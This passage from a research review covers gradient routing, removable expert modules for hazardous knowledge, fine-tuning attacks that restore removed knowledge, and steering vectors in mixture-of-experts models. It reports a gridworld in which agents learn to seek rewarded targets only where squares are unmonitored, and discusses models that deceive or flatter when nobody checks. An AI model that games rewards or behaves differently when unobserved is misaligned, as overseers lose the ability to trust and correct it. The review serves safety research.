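| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering on every measure, even though filtering needed five separate training runs. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text, removed less of the unwanted knowledge, and fine-tuning almost completely reversed the removal. DEMix did poorly because each of its experts had to learn basic English from its own share of the stories, without a common core.

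In one sample prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside. With the module for alien encounters on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it still wrote a coherent story, but the boy found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

Roland and colleagues could adjust the separation by changing the probability that the core learns from a restricted topic. As they raised it from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for kept topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics. As in the Wikipedia experiment, sharing improves the full version but leaves the restricted version with more of the knowledge it is meant to lack. Increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 had little effect on the kept topics, and the removed topics remained clearly worse.

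### Four dual-use subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on real text. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had their own module and about 40 million tokens of data, or 0.25% of the total. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. Because the general data included ordinary scientific papers, a model without virology would still have learned how papers are written, so any deficit on virology papers would come from their content.

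Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with only the core and four with one module each. GRAM again closely matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. To test whether the removed knowledge could be recovered, they fine-tuned on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, until the error stopped falling. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. This test represents an attacker with little data. Someone with far more could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

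A provider can also turn a module on gradually. As the multiplier on the virology module's output increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio for virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while performance on general text was unaffected. Several modules can run at once. With all four on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although GRAM had never trained in that configuration. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 versions of the model, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered training run.

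### Training with half of the labels

To test absorption on this kind of data, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and trained models with 400 million parameters. On unlabelled text, GRAM ran and updated the core and every module. They trained the filtered model on unlabelled text as if it were general text, just as a real filter would let through anything it failed to flag.

With all its modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. GRAM's lower ratio on the restricted subjects is its clearest advantage over filtering in the study, and it matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

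The test is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the unlabelled half was the same kind of text as the labelled half. A real classifier tends to miss unusual examples, which may have less in common with what the module has learned. The researchers also made the modules much smaller for this experiment and reported results only with all of them off, so it doesn't show how well the model performs on the restricted subjects with their modules on. They consider absorption a plausible explanation but haven't tested it directly.

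### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, increasing the data in proportion, and kept only virology at every size. As filtered models grew, they fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects but not on those they kept. GRAM followed the same trend. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general English from a specialist text, while larger ones learn more of its specialist content, which a model without that text can't learn from the rest of its data.

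Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with size, partly because the test kept the fine-tuning data at about half a million tokens while the training data grew a hundredfold, which made the attack relatively weaker. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM was unexpectedly good at virology with the module on. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches at that size, so it isn't evidence of a benefit from scale. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

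*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports later uses of gradient routing in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but these were in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

### Adapters do nearly as well

A low-rank adapter is a small addition to a trained model. The developer freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Roland and colleagues first trained a model on general text only, then trained one adapter for each restricted subject. Each adapter had the same number of parameters as a GRAM module. Without a subject's adapter, the model has had no training on the labelled text for that subject.

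With complete labels and one subject at a time, adapters matched GRAM at 800 million parameters, and as the models grew, they stayed as close to filtering as GRAM did. They did worse when several were used together. When half of the labels were missing, their ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, the same as for filtering. The setting may also have favoured adapters, since there was little text on each subject and the models were trained on it only briefly.

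In a smaller experiment, the researchers built GRAM's modules as adapters and the adapters as small feed-forward networks. Neither change made much difference. The results depended on how they trained the removable parts and hardly at all on the parts' form. This counts against any special role for experts, because a developer with good labels could get much the same control by adding adapters to a dense model.

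### What the modules may not separate

Roland and colleagues warn that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap too much, such as vaccine and weapons work that draw on the same virology. Shilov and colleagues add that someone could supply the missing information in the prompt, as they could with models trained on filtered data.

The GRAM experiments measured prediction error on text, not whether a model could answer questions or help with laboratory work. Models with lower error are usually more capable, but a small rise in error could accompany a large loss of ability, and a large rise could accompany a small loss. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive instruction tuning and the other training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That training could reinforce the separation or gradually move knowledge out of the modules.

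### Assigned experts in a model with a router

REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into new experts, gives the best available evidence on both the router and later training. Jin and colleagues masked gradients and also trained the routers to send biology text to the new experts, which ended up with 65–76% of the gate weight on such text. A learned router can therefore work with assigned experts, at least when training explicitly rewards the assignment.

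Masking was less effective in a finished model. In Intern-S2, accuracy on hazardous biology questions was still 68.4% after deletion when masking was used alone. The full method, before its final round of unlearning, reduced this only to 64.3%. Blocking updates keeps new biology out of the original experts but doesn't remove the biology they already contain, which is why GRAM and selective masking start at the beginning of pretraining.

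The new experts held much of what the model needed. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, adding them back to the cleaned model raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. They also mattered during later training. Jin and colleagues repeated that training on the public versions, which lack the new experts, as an outsider would have to.

| Model | Before further training | Trained with the new experts, then deleted | Trained without the new experts |
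|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Without the new experts, the model recovered much of its biology knowledge. A developer who trains a model further should therefore keep the assigned experts in place until that training ends. For an open model, the removal is much less durable than the developer would conclude from their own tests.

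### A removable part for every document

GRAM and REX need someone to decide in advance which few subjects matter. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead makes about 6 million Wikipedia articles individually removable. In each layer of a model with 1 billion parameters, 500 neurons run on all text, and each article also gets a fixed, random set of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000. Two articles share only 1.25 of these pool neurons on average.

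They don't block any updates. In the general neurons, updates for a fact that appears in one article compete with updates from every other article, but in the article's own neurons they meet little competition. The article's neurons therefore learn the fact first, and once they predict it correctly, the general neurons have little left to learn. The reasoning is much the same as for absorption.

With an article's neurons switched off, the model lost the facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared in other articles, closely matching a model trained without the article. Ghosal and colleagues trained a second model that treated the Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's neurons switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, while fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

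Preserving shared facts is useful for a copyright claim or a privacy request, but would be a problem for hazardous knowledge. Facts about a dangerous virus usually appear in many documents, so the general neurons would learn them, and switching off the neurons assigned to any one document would not remove those facts. The developer would have to group all those documents as a single source before training, which again requires labels.

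## Assigning behaviours to chosen experts

Each GRAM module covers a subject, and a developer can usually identify a text's subject by reading it. Behaviours such as honesty, refusal and deception are harder to assign, because they can occur in work on any subject, and harder to label. For example, "I ran the tests and they passed" is honest if the model ran the tests and deceptive if it didn't, and a classifier given only that sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

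Labels for behaviours may also be scarcest where they matter most. Cloud and colleagues point out that people may be least able to judge the hardest tasks, and that a model trained on rewards may learn to act differently when nobody can check. Labelling by subject avoids this problem, since a virology paper has the same content whether or not a classifier flags it.

Removing a behaviour is also harder than removing knowledge. Deception uses some of the same abilities as honest work, so deleting it could damage honest work. Removing virology knowledge makes a model worse at virology, but a model that has lost a behaviour still has to do something in the situations where that behaviour used to occur, and the rest of the network determines what it does.

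### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on behaviours in a small reinforcement-learning experiment, where training strengthens whatever actions lead to reward. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost placed at random. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond, but can check which one it reached only if that square is monitored. Each square has the same chance of being monitored, and the agent can see which ones are. If the chance is 10%, neither the diamond's square nor the ghost's is monitored in 81% of episodes.

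An obvious reward is −1 for reaching a monitored ghost and +1 for reaching any other target, but this rewards reaching an unmonitored ghost as much as reaching a diamond. Agents trained this way learned to avoid monitored ghosts and seek out nearby unmonitored ones. No reward function could fully specify the behaviour the developer wants, because the reward can't depend on information the developer doesn't have.

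For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two experts and a gate:

$$z = g\,E_{\text{diamond}}(s) + (1-g)\,E_{\text{ghost}}(s)$$

Here $s$ describes the grid, $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the gate computes from $s$, and a final layer turns $z$ into probabilities for the four possible moves. Both experts contribute at every step, unlike in top-k routing. The labels determine which expert learns from an episode.

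| End of episode | Diamond expert | Ghost expert | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored diamond | Learns | Doesn't learn | Learns to use the diamond expert |
| Monitored ghost | Doesn't learn | Learns | Learns to use the ghost expert |
| Unmonitored square | Learns | Learns | Learns as usual |

After training, they used only the diamond expert. On 512 new grids, it did better than both comparison methods even when only 1% of squares had been monitored in training. With 5% monitored, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much monitoring. Much of the other methods' improvement at higher monitoring levels came from the test itself, because more of the test grids then had monitored squares.

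Those two methods were the simple reward and data filtering. Data filtering discarded every episode whose ending the developer couldn't check, and it failed however long training continued. The filtered agent learned only from episodes that ended on monitored squares, so it probably never learned what to do when neither square was monitored. Lack of data didn't cause the failure, because an idealised version that trained on equally few episodes but could check every ending eventually succeeded.

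The diamond expert alone was therefore enough to produce the wanted behaviour, and seeking ghosts depended largely on the ghost expert. This is good evidence that a developer can assign a behaviour in advance with few labels. But the task was very easy to divide, because the two behaviours lead to different squares, the available labels are always right, and each expert can learn to cross a small grid by itself. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the remaining expert can act coherently alone, which won't always be true.

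*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* addresses the same problem and builds largely on research into reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. An unmonitored ghost is a simple example of such a flaw.

### Experts for four kinds of reasoning

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) gave a language model experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, modelled on networks in the human brain. They made four copies of every layer in a small dense model and added routers that send each token to one copy. Each copy includes its own attention, so these experts are larger than those in a standard mixture-of-experts model.

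They collected 3,055 worked answers to problems from 19 datasets and had GPT-4o label each phrase with one of the four experts. Training then had three stages:

1. The labels decided which expert processed each token, and only the experts learned.
2. The experts stayed fixed while the routers learned to choose between them.
3. The whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, without labels.

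The division lasted through the final stage, although nothing in that stage enforced it and the labelled examples were only about 0.3% of the total. Router probabilities for the social expert also correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence was about mental states.

Removing the logic expert caused a large drop in accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert caused large drops on most tasks, so a developer couldn't use it to control one ability without affecting others.

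The evidence for the social expert is weaker. None of the four benchmarks in the removal tests focuses on social reasoning. In sample replies, the model became more analytical and less empathetic without this expert. This shows that the expert affects the model's tone, but not how much social reasoning depends on it. If the expert does hold the model's understanding of other people, removing it to prevent manipulation would also make the model worse at comforting someone.

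General ability was slightly lower than that of a dense model trained on the same data. With a base model of 1 billion parameters, the average score on the four benchmarks was 25.1%, compared with 25.4% for the dense model. With 3 billion parameters, it was 39.4%, compared with 41.3%.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried standard experts, copying only the feed-forward networks and sharing the attention. The intended division appeared in a model with 1 billion parameters but not in models with 1.7 billion or 3 billion. Two smaller models divided the work only partly and often used the language expert whatever the subject. These results are discouraging for assigning kinds of reasoning to experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models. They don't rule it out, because REX trained the routers of much larger models to send biology text to chosen experts. But REX used an explicit penalty to do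 this, and biology is easier to recognise than a kind of reasoning.

### Safety experts with a dial

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, assigned a behaviour more directly by adding safety experts to trained dense models. They looked for the layers whose hidden states best let a simple classifier tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the best three layers, they kept the original feed-forward network as a general expert and added three copies of it as safety experts, along with a router that runs two of the four experts.

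The safety experts and routers were then trained on safe replies to 1,000 harmful requests, with the general expert excluded. Next, the routers were trained on the same requests and 915 harmless ones, while the experts stayed fixed. A penalty trained the routers to favour the safety experts for harmful requests and the general expert for harmless ones. If a router gives the safety experts a combined probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 for a harmful request and 1.61 for a harmless one.

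The operator can adjust the balance while the model runs, using a setting called the safety temperature, $\tau$, which ranges from 0 to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i/d}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/d}}, \qquad a_i = R_i + \Delta_i$$

$R_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$. The divisor $d$ is $1.5^m - 1$ plus a tiny number that prevents division by zero, where $m = 1 - 2|\tau - 0.5|$. As $\tau$ moves from 0.5 to either end of its range, $d$ falls from 0.5 almost to zero, which concentrates the gate weight on the experts with the highest adjusted scores. The adjustment $\Delta_i$ is $(0.5-\tau)C$ for the general expert and $(\tau-0.5)C/3$ for each safety expert, where $C$ is a constant. If the general expert scores 1.0, each safety expert scores 0.5, and $C$ is 3, the general expert gets 73% of the gate weight at $\tau = 0.5$ and 99.9% at $\tau = 0.25$. At $\tau = 0.75$, the router picks two safety experts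 instead.

The table shows results at 0.5, as percentages. The "one stage" models had the same extra experts, but these were trained together with the routers on all the requests. The harmless requests come from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses too readily.

| Model | Safe replies to jailbreaks, original | Ordinary fine-tuning | One stage | UpSafe°C | Harmless requests answered, original | UpSafe°C |
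|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 62 | 62 | 72 | 96 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 78 | 74 | 91 | 94 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58 | 71 | 66 | 81 | 97 | 91 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48 | 72 | 61 | 74 | 86 | 74 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43 | 65 | 64 | 70 | 93 | 83 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44 | 74 | 75 | 78 | 93 | 86 |

UpSafe°C gave the highest share of safe replies in every model, though five of the six models also refused more harmless requests than before. The scoring was lenient, because a reply counted as safe unless GPT-4o gave it the worst of five harm ratings. Ordinary fine-tuning is a weak comparison, since it trained about 21 million parameters in the Llama model, against about 1.6 billion for UpSafe°C. The one-stage models are a better comparison because they have the same extra experts. UpSafe°C's lead of 3 to 17 points over them suggests that training the experts and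 routers separately, with explicit labels for the routers, helps.

The model can refuse harmful requests without the safety experts. With the dial at 0, it behaves like the original, which in Llama's case already replied safely to 65% of jailbreaks and nearly all plainly harmful requests. The safety experts also contain more than safety behaviour. They began as copies of the general expert and apparently still do its work, since scores for general knowledge, coding and mathematics hardly changed as Sun and colleagues turned the dial up to 1, where the safety experts largely replace the general one. They are best described as alternative versions of a few layers, with a control for switching between them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the change by turning the dial to 0, just as they can undo other changes to router scores.

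### Adapters for the steps of a safe answer

In *Mixture of insighTful Experts (MoTE)*, Liu, Gou and colleagues (2025) divided a safe reply into three steps. The model analyses the request for risks, writes guidance for itself, and then answers. Each step has its own low-rank adapter, and all steps also use a shared adapter. The model starts each step by writing a marker that selects that step's adapter, so the method doesn't need a learned router.

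A 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had deliberately left without safety training was trained on 6,000 examples it had generated itself. The table shows how often it replied harmlessly to a set of harmful prompts.

| Version | Harmless replies |
|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% |
| Original model, prompted to follow the steps | 90.2% |
| One adapter for all steps | 90.9% |
| Separate experts, with a router choosing for each token | 92.6% |
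| MoTE | 94.5% |
| MoTE without the shared adapter | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning in steps, which the original model could do when prompted. Separate adapters added 3.6 points over a single adapter trained on the same data. Without the shared adapter, they did worse than the single adapter, so the separate steps depend on something they have in common.

Liu and colleagues didn't test removing each step's adapter separately, so their results show that these adapters help together but not that any one is necessary. None is clearly sufficient either, because the shared adapter always runs and the final answer can draw on the text of the earlier steps. Separating the steps is also easier than separating honesty from deception, because the markers label every token correctly.

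### Tests on sycophancy and deception

None of these three language-model studies tested whether a chosen expert controls deception or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. No published experiment seems to have assigned either trait to an expert in a language model before training and then removed that expert. The training data for AlKhamissi and colleagues' social expert included 20 examples about deceit, but these exercised the model's understanding of deceit, not its own honesty.

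*THESIS-MoE* (2026) looked for sycophancy in three mixture-of-experts models after training, searching whole mixture-of-experts blocks, single experts, attention blocks and individual attention heads. Its interventions removed up to 90% of the sycophancy caused by a user's stated belief, and it reports a favourable trade-off with general knowledge and reasoning. Sycophancy can therefore be localised well enough to reduce it selectively, but the search had to include attention as well as experts.

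*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a dense model, on examples where a misleading prompt had made it answer sycophantically. Copying the outputs of four attention heads from runs on plain prompts reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. If a mixture-of-experts model works in a similar way, much of its sycophancy could depend on attention rather than on experts. A developer who trained a "sycophancy expert" and then deleted it might find that the model was still sycophantic.

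### Whether success with knowledge carries over

The success with knowledge carries over to behaviours in one important respect, because a few labels can start a division that also holds for unlabelled cases. This happened in the grid with 5% monitoring and in AlKhamissi and colleagues' models with 3,055 labelled examples.

Lasting removal is less likely to carry over to training with rewards. Data filtering can keep a model from learning virology, but a model trained with rewards can learn a behaviour that appears nowhere in its training data if that behaviour earns reward. If Cloud and colleagues had deleted the ghost expert and kept training with the same rewards, the diamond expert could have learned to seek unmonitored ghosts as well. None of these studies tested whether a behaviour returns when training continues after its expert is deleted.

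The need for labels also creates a conflict that doesn't arise with knowledge. The ghost expert could learn only because the agent kept reaching monitored ghosts, so training couldn't punish the agent for reaching them. To assign deception to an expert in the same way, a developer would have to let the model benefit from deception they had caught, and rely on deleting the right expert afterwards. If the model had already learned to deceive only when nobody could check, there would be few labelled cases to train the deception expert on.

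## Selecting experts compared with steering internal representations

To assign a behaviour to an expert, a developer needs labelled examples of that behaviour during training. A steering vector also requires examples, but a couple of hundred can be enough, and the developer can compute the vector after training. Steering vectors also work on dense models, so if they controlled behaviour equally well, developers would have less reason to want experts that match behaviours.

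### How to compute a steering vector

The experimenter collects texts $D^+$ that show a behaviour and texts $D^-$ that don't, runs the model on both, and records the hidden state $h(x)$ for each text at a chosen layer. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

While the model runs, the experimenter adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state at that layer. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour.

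Suppose two truthful answers give the states (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two false ones give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the steering vector is their difference, (2, 1). The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common but keeps every consistent difference, including any the experimenter didn't intend. If the truthful answers are also shorter, adding the vector may make the model's answers shorter too.

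Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, such as sycophancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) computed them for 53 traits from replies a model had written under opposite instructions. In the dense model Qwen3-8B, 28 of the traits were steerable, meaning they scored below 70 out of 100 before steering and rose by at least 10 points with it. Another 24 were already strong and hardly changed. The effect of adding two vectors wasn't always predictable, because some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other.

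Subtracting a persona vector can also suppress a trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this for sycophancy and hallucination in three dense models. Scores for both traits fell below 6%, although they had started at only 4–34%. Replies mostly stayed coherent, but subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced coherence to 40%.

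### Unreliable effects and side effects

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29–43% of inputs, depending on the prompts used to compute the vector. For the behaviours hardest to steer, the share was about half.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about the model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it can hide disagreement between them. Two pairs with differences of (2, 1) and (2, 1) give the vector (2, 1), but so do two pairs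 with differences of (4, −1) and (0, 3), which point in very different directions. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Developers can partly predict these failures. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better in several model families when the hidden states for the two sets of examples were further apart. Developers may also be able to reduce the failures. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes the failures to directions in which a small change has a large effect that varies erratically between inputs. Its correction beat the standard vector in all 25 conditions tested, across three tasks and three model families.

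Subtracting a steering vector doesn't always have the opposite effect of adding it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found a consistent asymmetry between the two in Qwen 2.5-7B, using games that test traits such as altruism. This suggests that a trait and its opposite may not lie on one line in the model's internal representations.

Steering one trait can also change others. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness changed carelessness 18% as much as it changed nervousness. Tang and colleagues found a much larger side effect when they used persona vectors preventatively. This method adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, to reduce how much of the trait the model learns, and removes the vector afterwards.

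Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of hallucination, with and without a preventative hallucination vector. At full strength, the vector reduced the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the hallucination score was still 77%. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within one percentage point, so that test alone would have missed the change. Much of the improvement may have come from preventing damage, because fine-tuning on the hallucination examples had itself weakened refusal. Still, the vector's main effect was on refusal rather than hallucination. Sycophancy vectors had smaller effects, improving results on some safety tests and worsening them on others.

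### How a vector can change the choice of experts

In a dense model, the same feed-forward network processes the hidden state whether or not someone has edited it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router also reads the edited state. Its scores change from $W_r h$ to

$$W_r(h + \alpha v) = W_r h + \alpha W_r v$$

If $W_r v$ raises some scores more than others, adding the vector can send the token to different experts. An experiment meant to change the experts' input may therefore also change which experts receive it.

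Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, avoid this by removing the part of the vector that the router can detect. They look for a vector $\delta$ that is as close as possible to $v$ but satisfies $W_r \delta = 0$. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the rows of $W_r$. Then $QQ^{\top}v$ is the part of $v$ that lies in the directions the router reads, and subtracting it gives

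$$\delta = v - QQ^{\top}v$$

Every row of $W_r$ is a combination of the columns of $Q$, so $W_r QQ^{\top} = W_r$. Therefore $W_r\delta = W_r v - W_r v = 0$, and adding any multiple of $\delta$ leaves the scores unchanged. Ye and colleagues used the same geometry to split hidden states into visible and blind parts, and suggested that editing only the blind part could change what a model computes on without changing its routing.

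As an example, suppose the steering vector is (2, 1) and a layer has two experts, whose router rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The router's scores depend only on the hidden state's component along $q = (0.6, 0.8)$. The steering vector's component in that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and removing it gives the projected vector (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The table shows the results for a token whose hidden state is (1, −1.5), if one expert runs per token.

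| Vector added | New hidden state | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Expert that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1.5) | −0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | (3, −0.5) | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (1.8, −2.1) | −0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |

The drawback of the projection is that it shortened the vector, from 2.24 to 1. Real models have far more directions that don't affect routing. The router in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on at most 128 of 2,048 independent directions, so a random vector would lose only about 3% of its length. A steering vector may lose more, since Ye and colleagues found that routers rely most on the dimensions that already carry the largest activations. The condition is also slightly stricter than necessary, because raising every expert's score by the same amount would leave the routing unchanged too.

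Leaving one layer's scores unchanged doesn't protect later layers, because the experts and attention transform the edit and later routers read the result. RARE therefore also runs the model without steering and stores the state $h_0$ that each router received. In chosen layers of the steered run, it replaces the state $h'$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h_0 + (I - QQ^{\top})(h' - h_0)$$

This keeps the changes that don't affect the router and discards the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhang and colleagues steered 30 of the 48 layers and protected the routing in 37, which is a much broader intervention than adding one vector at one layer.

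### Truthfulness and factual editing

Zhang and colleagues tested RARE on six mixture-of-experts models. For truthfulness, they computed the vectors from 200 questions with true and false answers, then tested the model on another 200 questions, measuring how often it gave the true answer the highest probability among the options. For factual editing, they used 200 facts, each with a false replacement. They counted an edit as successful if the false answer became more probable than the original one. They also checked whether the model still preferred the original answer for a neighbouring fact.

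The table gives average percentages. RepE is an earlier steering method that doesn't protect the routing. The three versions of RARE differ only in how they compute the vector before the projection.

| Method | True answer preferred | Edits that succeeded | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0 | 16.8 | 85.0 |
| RepE | 42.2 | 28.8 | 68.8 |
| RARE, difference of averages | 46.5 | 80.4 | 13.8 |
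| RARE, adjusted for variation within each set | 55.8 | 94.8 | 39.5 |
| RARE, adjusted for how the sets' variation differs | 58.6 | 96.3 | 22.9 |

The best version raised truthfulness from 41.0% to 58.6%, and every model improved. But the tests don't show how much of this came from keeping the routing fixed, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run the best vector without the projection on either task. How they computed the vector clearly mattered, since with the projection in place, the plain difference of averages gained 5.5 points on truthfulness and the best vector gained 17.6. The truthfulness test also measured preferences among given answers, not what the model writes, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether steering for truthfulness affected general ability.

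The success rate for factual edits rose from 16.8% to 96.3%, but the share of neighbouring facts that survived fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. One likely reason is that each edit's two sets of examples ask the same question in five wordings, one set with the original answer and the other with the false one. The vector may therefore push the model towards the false answer whatever the question. If the edit moved the Space Needle from Seattle to Rome, the model might also place other Seattle landmarks in Rome, even if the experts stayed the same.

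### Whether routing follows content or behaviour

RARE is based on the idea that a model can behave differently while using much the same experts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving three models prepared replies to harmful requests and recording the routing on each reply. They compared the routing for two pairs of replies: a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request, and refusals of two different requests. The table shows how many of the eight most-used experts in each layer the replies in each pair shared, and how much the router's probabilities differed (0 means no difference).

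| Model | Shared experts, same request, different behaviour | Shared experts, different requests, both refused | Difference, same request | Difference, different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

Routing depended much more on the request than on whether the reply complied. If refusal phrases had dominated the routing, two refusals should have been routed more similarly than a refusal and a compliant reply.

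They also added a prefix that induces refusal to ordinary coding and translation requests. The prefix changed routing by only 0.01 for one task and 0.03 for the other, compared with a difference of 0.34 between the two tasks when both had the prefix. This is weaker evidence because they measured routing only on the words of the request, which were the same with and without the prefix. The test shows that an earlier instruction barely changes how the model routes those words, but it doesn't show how the model routes a refusal.

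Another comparison matched harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics. The difference was 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs. But the matching was loose. One pair matched plans to turn a city into ruins with plans to build a beautiful one, so the requests differed in content as well as intent.

### What differs between SteerMoE's paired texts

These results seem to conflict with SteerMoE, which finds experts linked to a behaviour by comparing routing on paired texts. Its safety pairs are built almost the same way as Zhang and colleagues' replies, with a refusal or a harmful answer following the same request. But Zhang and colleagues averaged the change in routing over all experts and found little, while SteerMoE picked out the experts whose routing changed most.

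Both findings can be true, because sharing 7.18 of eight experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B still leaves 0.82 different in each layer, or about 39 across 48 layers. That is more than the 5 to 20 experts that SteerMoE promoted to make models refuse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out experts linked to particular behaviours.

SteerMoE's paired examples differ in content as well as behaviour. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" contains almost nothing about the request, whereas a harmful answer discusses the requested subject in detail. If routing mainly follows content, some experts that SteerMoE labels unsafe may simply process detailed instructions.

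The faithfulness pairs control for wording better, since the comparison uses only the tokens of the same question. But in one version the question follows a Wikipedia passage, and attention carries information from the passage into the question's hidden states. The routing could therefore respond to the passage's subject, or just to the presence of a document. Fayyaz and colleagues also recorded the routing before the model answered, and the passages contained the correct answer, so the model could often have given the same answer from the document or from memory. This means the pairs don't directly compare answering from a document with ignoring it.

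Steering these experts still made models more faithful to documents with altered facts, so the experts do influence the behaviour. But the pairs don't show that the experts specialise in faithfulness. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) likewise found that experts flagged by routing statistics do not reliably predict effective steering directions.

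### Evidence that routing carries some behaviour

A model's routing carries information about how it is reasoning. Wang and colleagues, whose work on planning experts shortened models' reasoning, trained simple classifiers to predict the role of each token's sentence, such as planning, calculating or checking. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, classifiers using router scores from nine layers had an F1 score of 0.659, almost the same as those using the full hidden state from the best single layer (0.658). Always guessing the most common role gave 0.096.

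Wording doesn't explain all of this. When the classifiers labelled whole sentences, those using router scores reached 0.709, compared with 0.566 for those using word frequencies. Experts linked to a role in one dataset also helped to identify it in datasets on other subjects, with an average score of 0.768, where chance is 0.5.

This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' probe results, because a classifier can use a small difference if it is consistent. The roles also differ partly in content. Recalling a theorem takes different knowledge from multiplying two numbers, whereas a refusal and an answer to the same request may be about the same subject.

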